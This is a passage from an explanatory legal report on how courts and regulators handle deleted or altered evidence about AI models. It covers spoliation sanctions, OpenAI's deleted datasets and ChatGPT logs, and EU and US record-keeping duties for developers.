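Laster presumed five facts to be true, fewer than the shareholders had asked for, but did not declare them the winners. One of these facts was that McMahon had decided on the deal before WWE began its formal review of options. All five concerned McMahon and one other executive, so that the remaining defendants would not suffer for what those two had done. The defendants could still rebut the facts at trial, but only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Laster declined to add a rule from an earlier case that a party who destroyed evidence could not win on an issue with only his own testimony.

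Weingarten, in *WWE Sanctions Ruling Pins Down Spoliation Lesson*, suggests that this decision may be the most carefully calibrated of its kind in recent memory. The presumptions never reached trial because the parties were working on a settlement by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside WWE's Planned Defense of UFC Merger* (2026). In federal court, a finding of recklessness would have limited the shareholders to the lesser measures in step four.

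A judge can also increase the penalty as more facts emerge. In another Delaware case, the judge first shifted the burden of proof onto a company that had deleted thousands of documents. After a two-day trial, the judge found that the company had deleted them intentionally and added an adverse inference.

English courts have stayed closer to *Armory*. The New Law Journal notes that lawyers have recently invoked the case in disputes over phone hacking, professional negligence and personal injury. Judges decide most English civil cases without juries, so they can weigh missing evidence with the other evidence. In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal said that deliberate destruction counts against a party's credibility, and that a judge who cannot decide whom to believe may resolve the doubt against the party who destroyed the evidence. But a judge who has a clear view of the truth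 need not abandon it because evidence is missing. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* identifies the same reasoning in the duty of public authorities to be open about relevant facts when someone challenges their decisions in court.

| Court | Evidence | Least fault that can support an adverse inference |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Electronic | Intent to deprive |
| Federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont | Paper and objects | Negligence |
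| New York state courts | Including electronic | Negligence |
| Delaware Court of Chancery | Electronic | Recklessness |
| English civil courts | Any | No fixed level |

### Breaking a record-keeping rule

A law may require a company to keep certain records whether or not it expects a lawsuit. Robert Byrnie, who was 64, sued a Connecticut school district for age and sex discrimination after it rejected him for a part-time job as an art teacher. The district had destroyed hiring records that federal rules required it to keep. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), the appeals court held that breaking such a rule can count as the breach of duty needed for an adverse inference. The person asking for the inference must belong to the group that the rule protects, as a rejected applicant does, and must still prove fault and relevance.

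After the ruling, Wiggin and Dana's *Employer’s Failure to Keep Records May Result in Liability or Discrimination* (2001) warned that a missing file can both weaken an employer's defence and strengthen the employee's case. The EEOC generally requires private employers to keep hiring records for a year and, once someone files a charge, to keep the relevant ones until the case ends. Hogan Lovells' *Spoliation by Oversight* lists retention periods of one to six years under various employment laws, and 30 years for records of exposure to toxic substances.

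This route helps someone who learns of a problem late. If no one has complained, an employer that destroys an application two months after rejecting it may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit, but it has still broken the EEOC's rule.

The 2015 amendment, however, made it harder for a claimant to rely on a record-keeping rule when the lost records are electronic. According to the drafters' notes, a duty under some other law is not necessarily a duty to preserve evidence for a particular lawsuit. The claimant must still prove intent to deprive before a federal judge can draw an adverse inference about a deleted file.

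### A model overwritten after a complaint

Suppose the hiring tool from the earlier examples rejects a woman in March. On 10 April she writes to the company, says the tool favours men and threatens to sue. On 20 April the company retrains the tool to narrow the gap between men and women, and saves the new weights over the old ones.

The company's duty to preserve evidence began when it read her letter, if not earlier. The version of the tool that rejected her was relevant to her complaint, and the company controlled it.

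The weights are almost certainly electronically stored information, because they are numbers in a file and the federal rules use the term broadly, for data stored in any medium from which someone can obtain information. This classification helps the company, because the applicant must prove intent before a federal judge can draw an adverse inference. By contrast, Silvestri lost his whole case over physical evidence, a repaired car, without any finding that he or his lawyer had acted deliberately.

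Rule 37(e) applies only to information that is "lost", while the common-law definition of spoliation includes "significant alteration", as the District of Connecticut's *Ciacciarella v. Bronko* (2009) sets out. The company might therefore argue that it has lost nothing, since the tool still exists and runs. That argument looks weak if the company saved the April weights over the March weights, because the March weights are then gone. Similarly, the woman in *Ciacciarella* still had the device on which she had recorded several conversations, and she produced it, but one recording was missing and the device contained 15 minutes of silence instead. If the company had saved the new weights in a separate file, the retraining itself would have lost nothing.

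An exact copy of the March version would end the inquiry at step three, even if it turned up on a forgotten backup server. An older version is only a partial substitute. In *Twitty v. Ashcroft*, someone erased a videotape, but a DVD copy survived that differed only in tracking, colour and sound quality, and the court refused an adverse inference. Scheindlin refused one to Zubulake partly because the September tape held most of the emails from the missing August tape, though she made UBS pay for questioning some witnesses again.

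A February version of the hiring tool might have much the same overall gap between men and women as the March version, but it might not show how the March version treated this applicant. Chou and colleagues found that equally accurate models can reach opposite decisions about the same person. Repeating the March training from saved data has a similar weakness, because repeated runs rarely produce exactly the same weights.

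If no good substitute exists, the applicant has to explain how the loss hurts her case. She could say that her expert would have given the March version pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. The company can answer that its stored decisions from March show how the tool treated men and women. That answer may be enough if her claim is about overall approval rates, but the stored decisions would not let her test why the tool rejected her.

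Intent will usually be the hardest element to prove. The company had a good reason to retrain the tool, so the applicant has to focus on why it did not keep the old file. If it normally archived every version and deleted only this one, or overwrote the weights after its lawyers had told it to keep them, a judge could infer that it meant to deprive her of the evidence. If its software had always overwritten the previous version, carelessness would be the more likely explanation. In that case, she might get an order that stops the company from testifying that the March version was fair, or permission to tell the jury what happened to that version.

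The applicant would be in a stronger position if she had sued early and obtained a court order to preserve the March version. Allman (2015) notes in *Rule 37(e) Today* that courts deal with breaches of such orders under Rule 37(b), whose penalties do not require intent to deprive. A dated list of the company's model versions would also help her. Hoffer could not convince the judge that his missing video had ever existed, and someone outside a company may have the same trouble with a missing model.

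### Whether fixing a model counts as an admission

The company may worry that if it kept the March version and repaired the tool, a jury might treat the repair as an admission that the tool had been biased. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely prevents that. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side cannot use the measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The reasoning is that people repair things for many reasons, including ordinary caution, and would be slower to do so if every repair became evidence against them.

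The rule has exceptions. If the company testifies that no one could have made the tool fairer without ruining its accuracy, the applicant may use the April version to show that doing so was feasible. She may also use the retraining to contradict a witness or to show that the company controlled the tool. The rule also covers only repairs made after the injury. A man whom the April version rejected in May could use the April retraining as evidence, because the company retrained the tool before it rejected him.

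Rule 407 restricts evidence of later repairs. The March version is what the company repaired, so the applicant can ask to test it and show the jury the results. Many federal courts also treat an investigation into what went wrong as separate from the repair that follows it, so the company's own tests of the March version may be admissible too. The rule also does not prevent her from proving that the company overwrote the weights, if she does so to explain why the evidence is missing.

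The company can therefore repair the tool without destroying evidence, as long as it copies the March weights and the instructions, filters and other settings in use at the time before overwriting them. It can then release the retrained version right away, so nobody has to keep using a biased tool for the sake of a lawsuit.

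## What have courts done when the evidence is an AI model that keeps changing?

The hiring company and its overwritten weights are invented, but a copyright dispute in New York raises many of the same problems. Authors and news publishers say that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its models on their work without permission. OpenAI says this is fair use under American law. District Judge Sidney Stein oversees the combined cases. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides the disputes about evidence, and Stein can overrule her if she has clearly erred. Those disputes have mostly been about two datasets of books, which OpenAI deleted before anyone sued it, and records of ChatGPT conversations, some of which it kept deleting afterwards.

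### The deleted book datasets

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, according to Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026). OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors suing it, who say these versions are incomplete.

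It may matter which versions of Books1 OpenAI recovered. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025) says that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on one version and GPT-3.5 on another. If so, a recovered copy could be genuine and still lack a book that one of the models was trained on. Membership inference would often be too weak to show that the model was trained on the missing book.

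The authors have spent much of the case trying to find out why OpenAI deleted the datasets. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer at OpenAI, testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision to delete them. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer further questions on the grounds of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications about legal advice. In June OpenAI withdrew its statements about non-use, and in July it said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

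The authors allege that OpenAI was still using the datasets when it deleted them. They add that OpenAI, by its own account, has never deleted any other training dataset. Stein did not decide whether the datasets were in use.

In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege and so had to hand over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion. Stein set her ruling aside in February 2026. They disagreed about the effect of three things OpenAI had done.

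| What OpenAI did | Wang's view | Stein's view |
|---|---|---|
| Said it deleted the datasets because of non-use | It disclosed one reason, so it could not keep the others secret | The statement revealed no legal advice |
| Changed what it said about the reasons | It made its privilege claims a moving target | Some of its wording was "inartful" and one instruction to Trinh was improper, but it had consistently claimed privilege for legal advice |
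| Denied that it infringed copyright wilfully | The denial amounted to a claim of good faith, which put its state of mind in dispute | A denial is not a good-faith defence, and OpenAI had promised not to offer one |

That promise could increase the damages OpenAI has to pay. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant infringed wilfully, but can reduce the award to $200 if the defendant proves that it acted in good faith. OpenAI kept its lawyers' advice secret, but it cannot have employees testify that they believed the copying was lawful.

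The two judges agreed that the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that help a client commit or conceal a crime or fraud, did not apply. The authors argued that OpenAI had deleted the datasets to hide criminal copyright infringement. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and rejected the argument because the deletion came after the alleged crime of downloading the books. Stein found her conclusion reasonable, especially because OpenAI had eventually handed over the copies it recovered.

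### Why it is hard to punish an early deletion

The authors had also argued that OpenAI destroyed evidence by deleting the datasets while facing "substantial legal uncertainty". Both judges thought the authors had given too few facts to justify lifting the privilege on this ground. Neither judge ruled that the deletion was proper, and the authors could still ask for sanctions. In July 2026 they were planning a separate motion for sanctions, according to a brief by News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers suing OpenAI.

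Timing will be the authors' main obstacle. OpenAI deleted the datasets in mid-2022, before it launched ChatGPT, and the authors' lawsuits began in 2023. Under Rule 37(e), they would have to show that OpenAI already expected litigation when it deleted the datasets. Doubt about whether a practice is legal is weaker evidence of that expectation than a threat from a particular person, such as the rejected applicant's letter. If doubt alone were enough, a company working with any new technology might have to keep everything, the burden Scheindlin wanted to avoid.

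The best evidence of what OpenAI expected in 2022 is probably what it wrote to its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice of every kind, so OpenAI can claim it without admitting that it expected a lawsuit. The authors can still use the surrounding facts. Trinh identified people who took part in the decision, said when they made it, and testified that outside lawyers were involved. Scheindlin relied on similar facts in *Zubulake*, but the supervisor in that case also admitted having a lawsuit in mind. A company may consult lawyers about deleting pirated books simply because it wants to stop possessing them.

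Even if the authors prove that the duty had begun, the recovered copies may count as an adequate replacement, and an adverse inference would still require proof of intent. The ordinary rules therefore put a developer in a strong position if it deletes training data early, before anyone outside knows what it contains.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The dispute about ChatGPT's conversation logs is different, because much of the deletion took place after The New York Times sued on 27 December 2023. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. The logs record what earlier versions wrote, which the publishers cannot learn by questioning the current version because OpenAI has since changed the models and added a filter against such repetition.

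The Times asked OpenAI to preserve this material in January 2024. A year later, the Times and the other publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete.

OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations would add nothing useful because it was already keeping tens of billions of others. Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused three days later. She noted that this argument assumed the deleted conversations were much like the ones OpenAI had kept. She gave the example of someone who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the evidence.

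Her point is about biased sampling. Let *r* be the true share of conversations that reproduce an article, *d*₁ the fraction of those that users delete, and *d*₀ the fraction of other conversations that they delete. When *r* is small, the share in the surviving logs is approximately

*r* × (1 − *d*₁)/(1 − *d*₀).

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 reproduces an article, and that users delete half of those conversations but only a tenth of the rest. About 0.056% of the surviving conversations would then reproduce an article, little more than half the true rate of 0.1%. A larger sample would not correct the error, because it would come from the same surviving logs. Nobody had shown that ChatGPT's users behaved this way, and Wang asked the two sides to propose a way to find out.

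The order affected many people outside the lawsuit, including those who had deleted their chats or used a temporary mode. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented" violation of privacy and a "dangerous precedent", according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Stein rejected its objection. He thought OpenAI's agreement with its users allowed it to keep their data for a legal process, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

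That answers whether OpenAI could lawfully keep the chats, but keeping them still reduced users' privacy. An order that covers everybody's deleted conversations is a crude way to find the few that quote a newspaper. Wang ended the duty to save newly deleted chats in October 2025, about five months after she imposed it. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the logs OpenAI had already saved stayed available, and that it still had to keep data from certain flagged accounts.

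The publishers then asked to examine a sample of 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later resisted handing over all 20 million, but Wang ordered it to. Stein upheld her order in January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

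In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This order deals most directly with a changing system. If the publishers had received only later logs, they might have concluded that ChatGPT seldom repeated articles, when the filter was preventing it.

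Old logs are a partial substitute for an old model. They show how it answered real users, including people who were not trying to make it copy anything. But the publishers cannot use them to run new tests on the old model, such as checking whether it could complete an article that no user mentioned.

### The request for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. Much of their argument relies on the second deposition of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, in April. The table separates the publishers' allegations from OpenAI's position and from what Wang had said by the time they filed. Her comments are as the publishers report them.

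| What the publishers allege | OpenAI's position | What Wang had said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told the court that it could not search its training data or logs for their articles, although it had already done so | It had no existing tool that did what the publishers were asking | Monaco was poorly prepared for his first deposition and must testify again |
| It deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and continued after the May 2025 order | In 2025 it said that it was taking what steps it could to comply and that the deleted logs would add little | Whether it complied with the order was an "ongoing issue" |
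| It replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the 20 million sample, which skewed the results | It attributed 731,402 of the replacements to a processing error | No comment reported |
| It made 19 billion redactions to the sample | It used an AI tool and made the redactions "intentionally robust" | The redacted data was "unusable" |

The allegation about searching also affects the privacy argument. Wang's order covered every deleted conversation partly because OpenAI said it could not pick out the relevant ones. If OpenAI already had a suitable search tool, it might have been able to preserve the publishers' evidence without keeping so many strangers' chats. The two sides dispute whether its tools could have done this on the full set of logs.

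The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose. They also want it to find that the complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. That would be harsher than Laster's ruling in the WWE case, where the defendants could still rebut the facts he presumed. The publishers also want the jury to hear about the findings and OpenAI to pay their costs.

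The rule the publishers rely on depends on when OpenAI deleted the conversations. For those deleted before the order of 13 May 2025, the strongest penalties under Rule 37(e) require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive the publishers of the evidence. The publishers themselves say that users had deleted many of these chats or chosen not to save them. Routine deletion at users' request is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide the chats, although the Times had already asked it to stop. For deletions after the order, the publishers can use Rule 37(b), under which they would have to show that OpenAI violated the order but would not need to prove intent.

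OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in August, the company said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also described its conduct as routine in a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

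In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how its own staff used OpenAI's models. That evidence could matter to the defence because it might show how the newspaper benefited from the technology it is suing over.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to decide the publishers' cases without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's public list of filings and rulings in the litigation, which runs to the end of October, mentions neither the sanctions motion nor a decision on it. The publishers' claims remain allegations unless a judge accepts them.

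### When a company has changed what its model produces

If a filter or further training stops a model from reproducing a text, a court has to decide what the model's new behaviour proves about its earlier behaviour. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta in California for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had fine-tuned the models partly to prevent them from producing infringing text, so the court treated the fine-tuning data as relevant in a discovery order.

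This seems right, because if Llama fails to continue a novel, the fine-tuning data could help show whether Meta trained it not to, and which kinds of copying the company had tried to prevent. Rule 407 restricts the use of repairs as proof of fault at trial, but it does not limit what a party must hand over in discovery.

However, the court limited the plaintiffs' discovery to post-training data because the raw dataset was so much larger, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026). In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on fair use. That ruling concerned whether the copying was lawful, so it did not show how well the fine-tuning evidence would work in a case where the copying itself was disputed.

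*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, shows that a change to an AI system can end one claim but not another. Getty, a photograph agency, sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming in part that the generator's pictures copied its photographs. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the examples, and Getty dropped that claim. Getty's trade mark claim succeeded to a limited extent, and the judge found infringement in some pictures that older versions of the model had produced with Getty's watermarks.

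Blocking a prompt may fully satisfy a request that the company stop producing certain pictures, even though it gives a court little evidence of what the model learned. Getty had less reason to continue with that claim once the pictures had stopped. A claim about past infringement is different, because releasing a better model this year does not undo last year's trade mark infringement.

But the second kind of claim requires evidence of what the old version did. Getty had watermarked pictures, which are easy to keep. A job applicant may have only a rejection letter, so she would need the old model itself.

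### Having to justify access without having it

Cen and colleagues studied disputes over evidence from AI and other automated systems. They found that courts often will not order a company to open its system until the claimant explains what the evidence would prove, which the claimant cannot do without seeing some of it. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to analyse DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In a California case, *Chubbs*, the court thought that published descriptions and validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in *Pickett*, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and was acknowledged for his work on the seventh.

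The defendant in *Pickett* could also point to a real example of an error that only the code would show. A court in an earlier case had forced the disclosure of the code of FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit had found that FST excluded some of the data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and its documentation did not reveal this. Most claimants have no such example, and they cannot get one unless a court is willing to order the first disclosure.

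The figure of 21 out of 24 covers one program and mostly concerns source code. It isn't a general refusal rate for AI evidence, especially since Wang repeatedly ordered OpenAI to produce its logs. TrueAllele's code could at least be preserved while the parties argued, but delay is more dangerous when a company routinely replaces or deletes the evidence.

In *Mehrara*, a Canadian immigration case, officers used a tool called Chinook, which displayed applicants' information in spreadsheets that the government deleted every day. The court regarded Chinook as an organisational aid and the officer as the decision-maker, and it did not grant access to the spreadsheets or to other records of how the tool worked. The applicant therefore could not test whether the display had influenced the refusal.

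Access can also be of little use to a claimant who lacks the means to use it. Cen and colleagues list expertise, computing power and infrastructure, as well as the model, data, documentation and logs, among the things that companies have and claimants need. OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines to search its training data on. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI says the loss followed a change that the Times had requested, and that no underlying data was lost.

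The two sides later agreed to search for the articles by web address and by matching six-word sequences. OpenAI would run the searches, sparing the publishers much of the technical work. But the method can miss an article that another website has paraphrased or quoted in short pieces.

### A test for granting access

Cen and colleagues propose that judges decide disputes over access in three steps:

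1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
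3. The company may offer an alternative, such as supervised testing. It must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not lower the ratio accepted in the second step.

For the second step, they measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access elsewhere, and risk by the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the rejected applicant's baseline is being able to send test applications to the hiring tool. If that access is worth $200,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $1 million loss, the ratio of benefit to risk is 200,000/50,000, or 4. If she asks instead for a copy of the weights, worth $2 million and carrying a 10% chance of a $20 million loss, the ratio is 1 and her request fails. If her expert examines the weights on the company's computers and cannot copy them, the chance of loss might fall to 1%. The ratio would then rise to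 10, and the request would pass.

The calculation makes both sides explain what they need and what they fear, which is better than a bare claim of trade secrecy. But the numbers are likely to be unreliable, because the company knows the most about its possible losses and has good reason to exaggerate them. A judge would often need an independent expert to check the company's estimate.

Deleted models cause a more serious problem. Cen and colleagues discuss a publisher that wants to compare models released before and after it published an article. If only the later models can reproduce the article, ordinary prediction is an unlikely explanation. The developer may reply that it has retired the earlier models and cannot easily run them, and it could then offer to search its training data instead. The judge should accept this offer only if the search would be as useful to the publisher as the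 comparison.

That works if the developer still has the training data. In the hiring case, suppose the company has overwritten the March version and has nothing equivalent to offer, so neither side can run the model that rejected the applicant. If she needs that model to prove her claim, she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has, and her request fails at the first step. A judge could avoid rewarding the deletion by considering what the company had when she complained, instead of what it has when the case reaches court.

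## Which duties to keep records already bind AI developers?

A judge who looks back to the day the applicant complained can help her only if the company still had the March version that day. A rule that required developers to keep records before anyone complained would protect her better. The European Union, California and New York have passed such rules, but nearly all of them cover documents about a model or records of what it did. None of the main ones automatically requires a developer to keep a runnable copy of each version.

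### Documents and logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two sets of record-keeping duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for scoring borrowers. The other covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities enforce most of the first set, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the second.

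In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other sensitive uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation changed little about which records developers must keep.

| Duty | Who it binds | What they must keep | For how long | Who can demand it | Does it cover weights? |
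|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk documentation | Developer | Description of the system, its training and its tests | 10 years after release | National authority or AI Office | No |
| High-risk logs | Developer, and the business using the system | Automatic records of the system's operation | At least 6 months | National authority or AI Office | No |
| General-purpose model documentation | Developer | Description of the model, its training and its test results | No general period | AI Office or national authority | No |
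| Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Earlier versions of that documentation | 10 years after release | AI Office | No |
| Retention order | Company named in the order | Whatever data and documents the AI Office considers necessary | As the order states | AI Office | Probably, if the order includes them |

The developer's documentation for a high-risk system must identify the version, explain how it relates to earlier ones, describe the design and the training data, and include dated and signed test reports. The applicant could therefore prove that the March version had existed, which Hoffer could not do for his missing video, and show how it had scored on the company's own tests. But the documentation only describes the system, so nobody could use it to run the March version.

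The logs must record enough events for the developer to trace risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not generally require a full copy of every input and answer. Six months is also a short time to keep them. A woman the hiring tool rejected in March might not learn until November that it had favoured men, and by then the company could have deleted the logs unless another law required it to keep them longer.

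The law also treats systems already on the market more leniently. If a company starts selling a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to that tool only once the company significantly changes its design, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether retraining counts as a significant change may depend on how thorough it is. A company could therefore retrain a biased tool in 2028 and have the tool's first compulsory documentation describe the repaired version.

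The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its documentation up to date, but updating a document can erase the description of the earlier model. The Act requires only the EU representative of a foreign developer to keep a copy for a set period, which is ten years. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

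Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators access to their most powerful models, including the version of each with the fewest safeguards. However, the Code is voluntary, Meta declined to sign it, and the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A signatory could also delete a model in the first year while keeping the documents about it for ten years.

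### What the Commission can inspect

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, without having to rely on the developer's documents, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

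Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. Its experts may get white-box access, which means they may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and may get every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

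The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer that cannot see the evaluators' questions cannot prepare for them as Meta did in Japan, although it will still know that an evaluation is under way.

None of this applies to a model version that no longer exists. The implementing regulation requires the developer to give access to the model that the Commission is evaluating, but not to keep earlier versions. Yet the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and steps such as a request for access restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In 2030, the Commission could fine a developer for conduct in 2027, even though the model involved might have been gone since 2028.

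In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The list of measures is open-ended, so an order to preserve a particular version may be possible. But the Commission would first need evidence of an infringement and of a risk of serious damage, and it might have trouble finding either without the model.

### Ordering a company to keep evidence

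In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. A spokesman summarised the order as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them", according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. People had been using Grok to make sexual images of women and children. The Commission described the order as preventive and had not yet opened an investigation into the chatbot, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content.

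The CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that the order was based on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission could issue it before deciding whether to investigate. If "data" includes weights, X could still retrain Grok as long as it kept the version that had produced the images. But the order could not recover that version if X had already overwritten it.

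The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a similar power under the AI Act. It can order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" to assess compliance. The clause does not require the Office to suspect an infringement first. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so an order could probably cover them, along with the system prompt, filters and settings.

The power applies to AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The AI Office could therefore use its own retention power in a case like Grok's.

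National authorities supervise many other systems. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, a national authority would supervise the financial firm's assistant because the firm built it on another company's model. A national authority would also supervise a narrow hiring tool that an employer trained itself.

A company that disobeys a retention order faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make companies submit to inspections or answer questions, but enforcing retention orders is not among the listed uses. Daily penalties also cannot restore a file that the company has deleted. The fines go to the EU's budget, so they do not compensate a person who needed the file to prove a claim.

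### When a defendant does not disclose evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can weaken companies' position in court if they fail to produce evidence, though it does not tell them which records to keep. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A system already on sale by then stays under the old law unless a later update substantially modifies it.

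The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither the rejected job applicant nor the financial firm's client could use it.

Suppose instead that a medical app tells a woman to take three times the right dose of a drug, and she ends up in hospital. Her case would go roughly as follows:

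1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as screenshots of the advice and her hospital records.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
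4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The woman still has to prove her injury and its connection to the defect, though other presumptions may help her with the connection.

The third step favors the claimant much more than Rule 37(e) does in the United States. She doesn't have to show that the developer meant to deprive her of evidence. She also gets a presumption that the app was defective, which is the central question in the case, and not only a presumption about what the missing evidence contained.

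The phrase "at its disposal" weakens this disclosure duty. If, by the time the woman complained, the developer had overwritten the version that gave the advice, it has no copy to disclose. It could hand over its remaining documents and argue that it has complied in full. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, and courts may disagree about whether to accept this argument from a developer that deleted the version itself.

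A separate presumption may help her. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, especially because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect once she shows that it is likely. A missing model could reasonably count as part of that difficulty. But she would still need some evidence that the app was probably defective, and the missing model might have been the best source of that evidence.

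Responsibility is harder to settle when one company modifies another's model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as the manufacturer of the modified model. They point out that if someone keeps the original version, testers can run it to check whether the original or the changes caused a harmful answer. If the original behaves well under standard tests, they think it reasonable to blame the changes.

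That inference seems a little hasty, because the original model may have had a weakness that only the app's medical questions exposed. Still, the test gives the original developer a reason to keep old versions even if no rule requires it, since an old version might clear the developer of blame. A developer that expects its model to fail the test has a reason not to keep them.

### State laws in the United States

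California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Before releasing a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must publish a report about it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

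Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in these documents, but must keep the uncensored information for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The retention rule covers only what the developer wrote about the model. A developer that substantially retrains a model must publish a new report but may delete the old weights.

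New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's, though developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days.

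Even the stronger version did not require developers to keep the model itself, so an outsider could have had complete instructions for repeating a test but no model to run it on.

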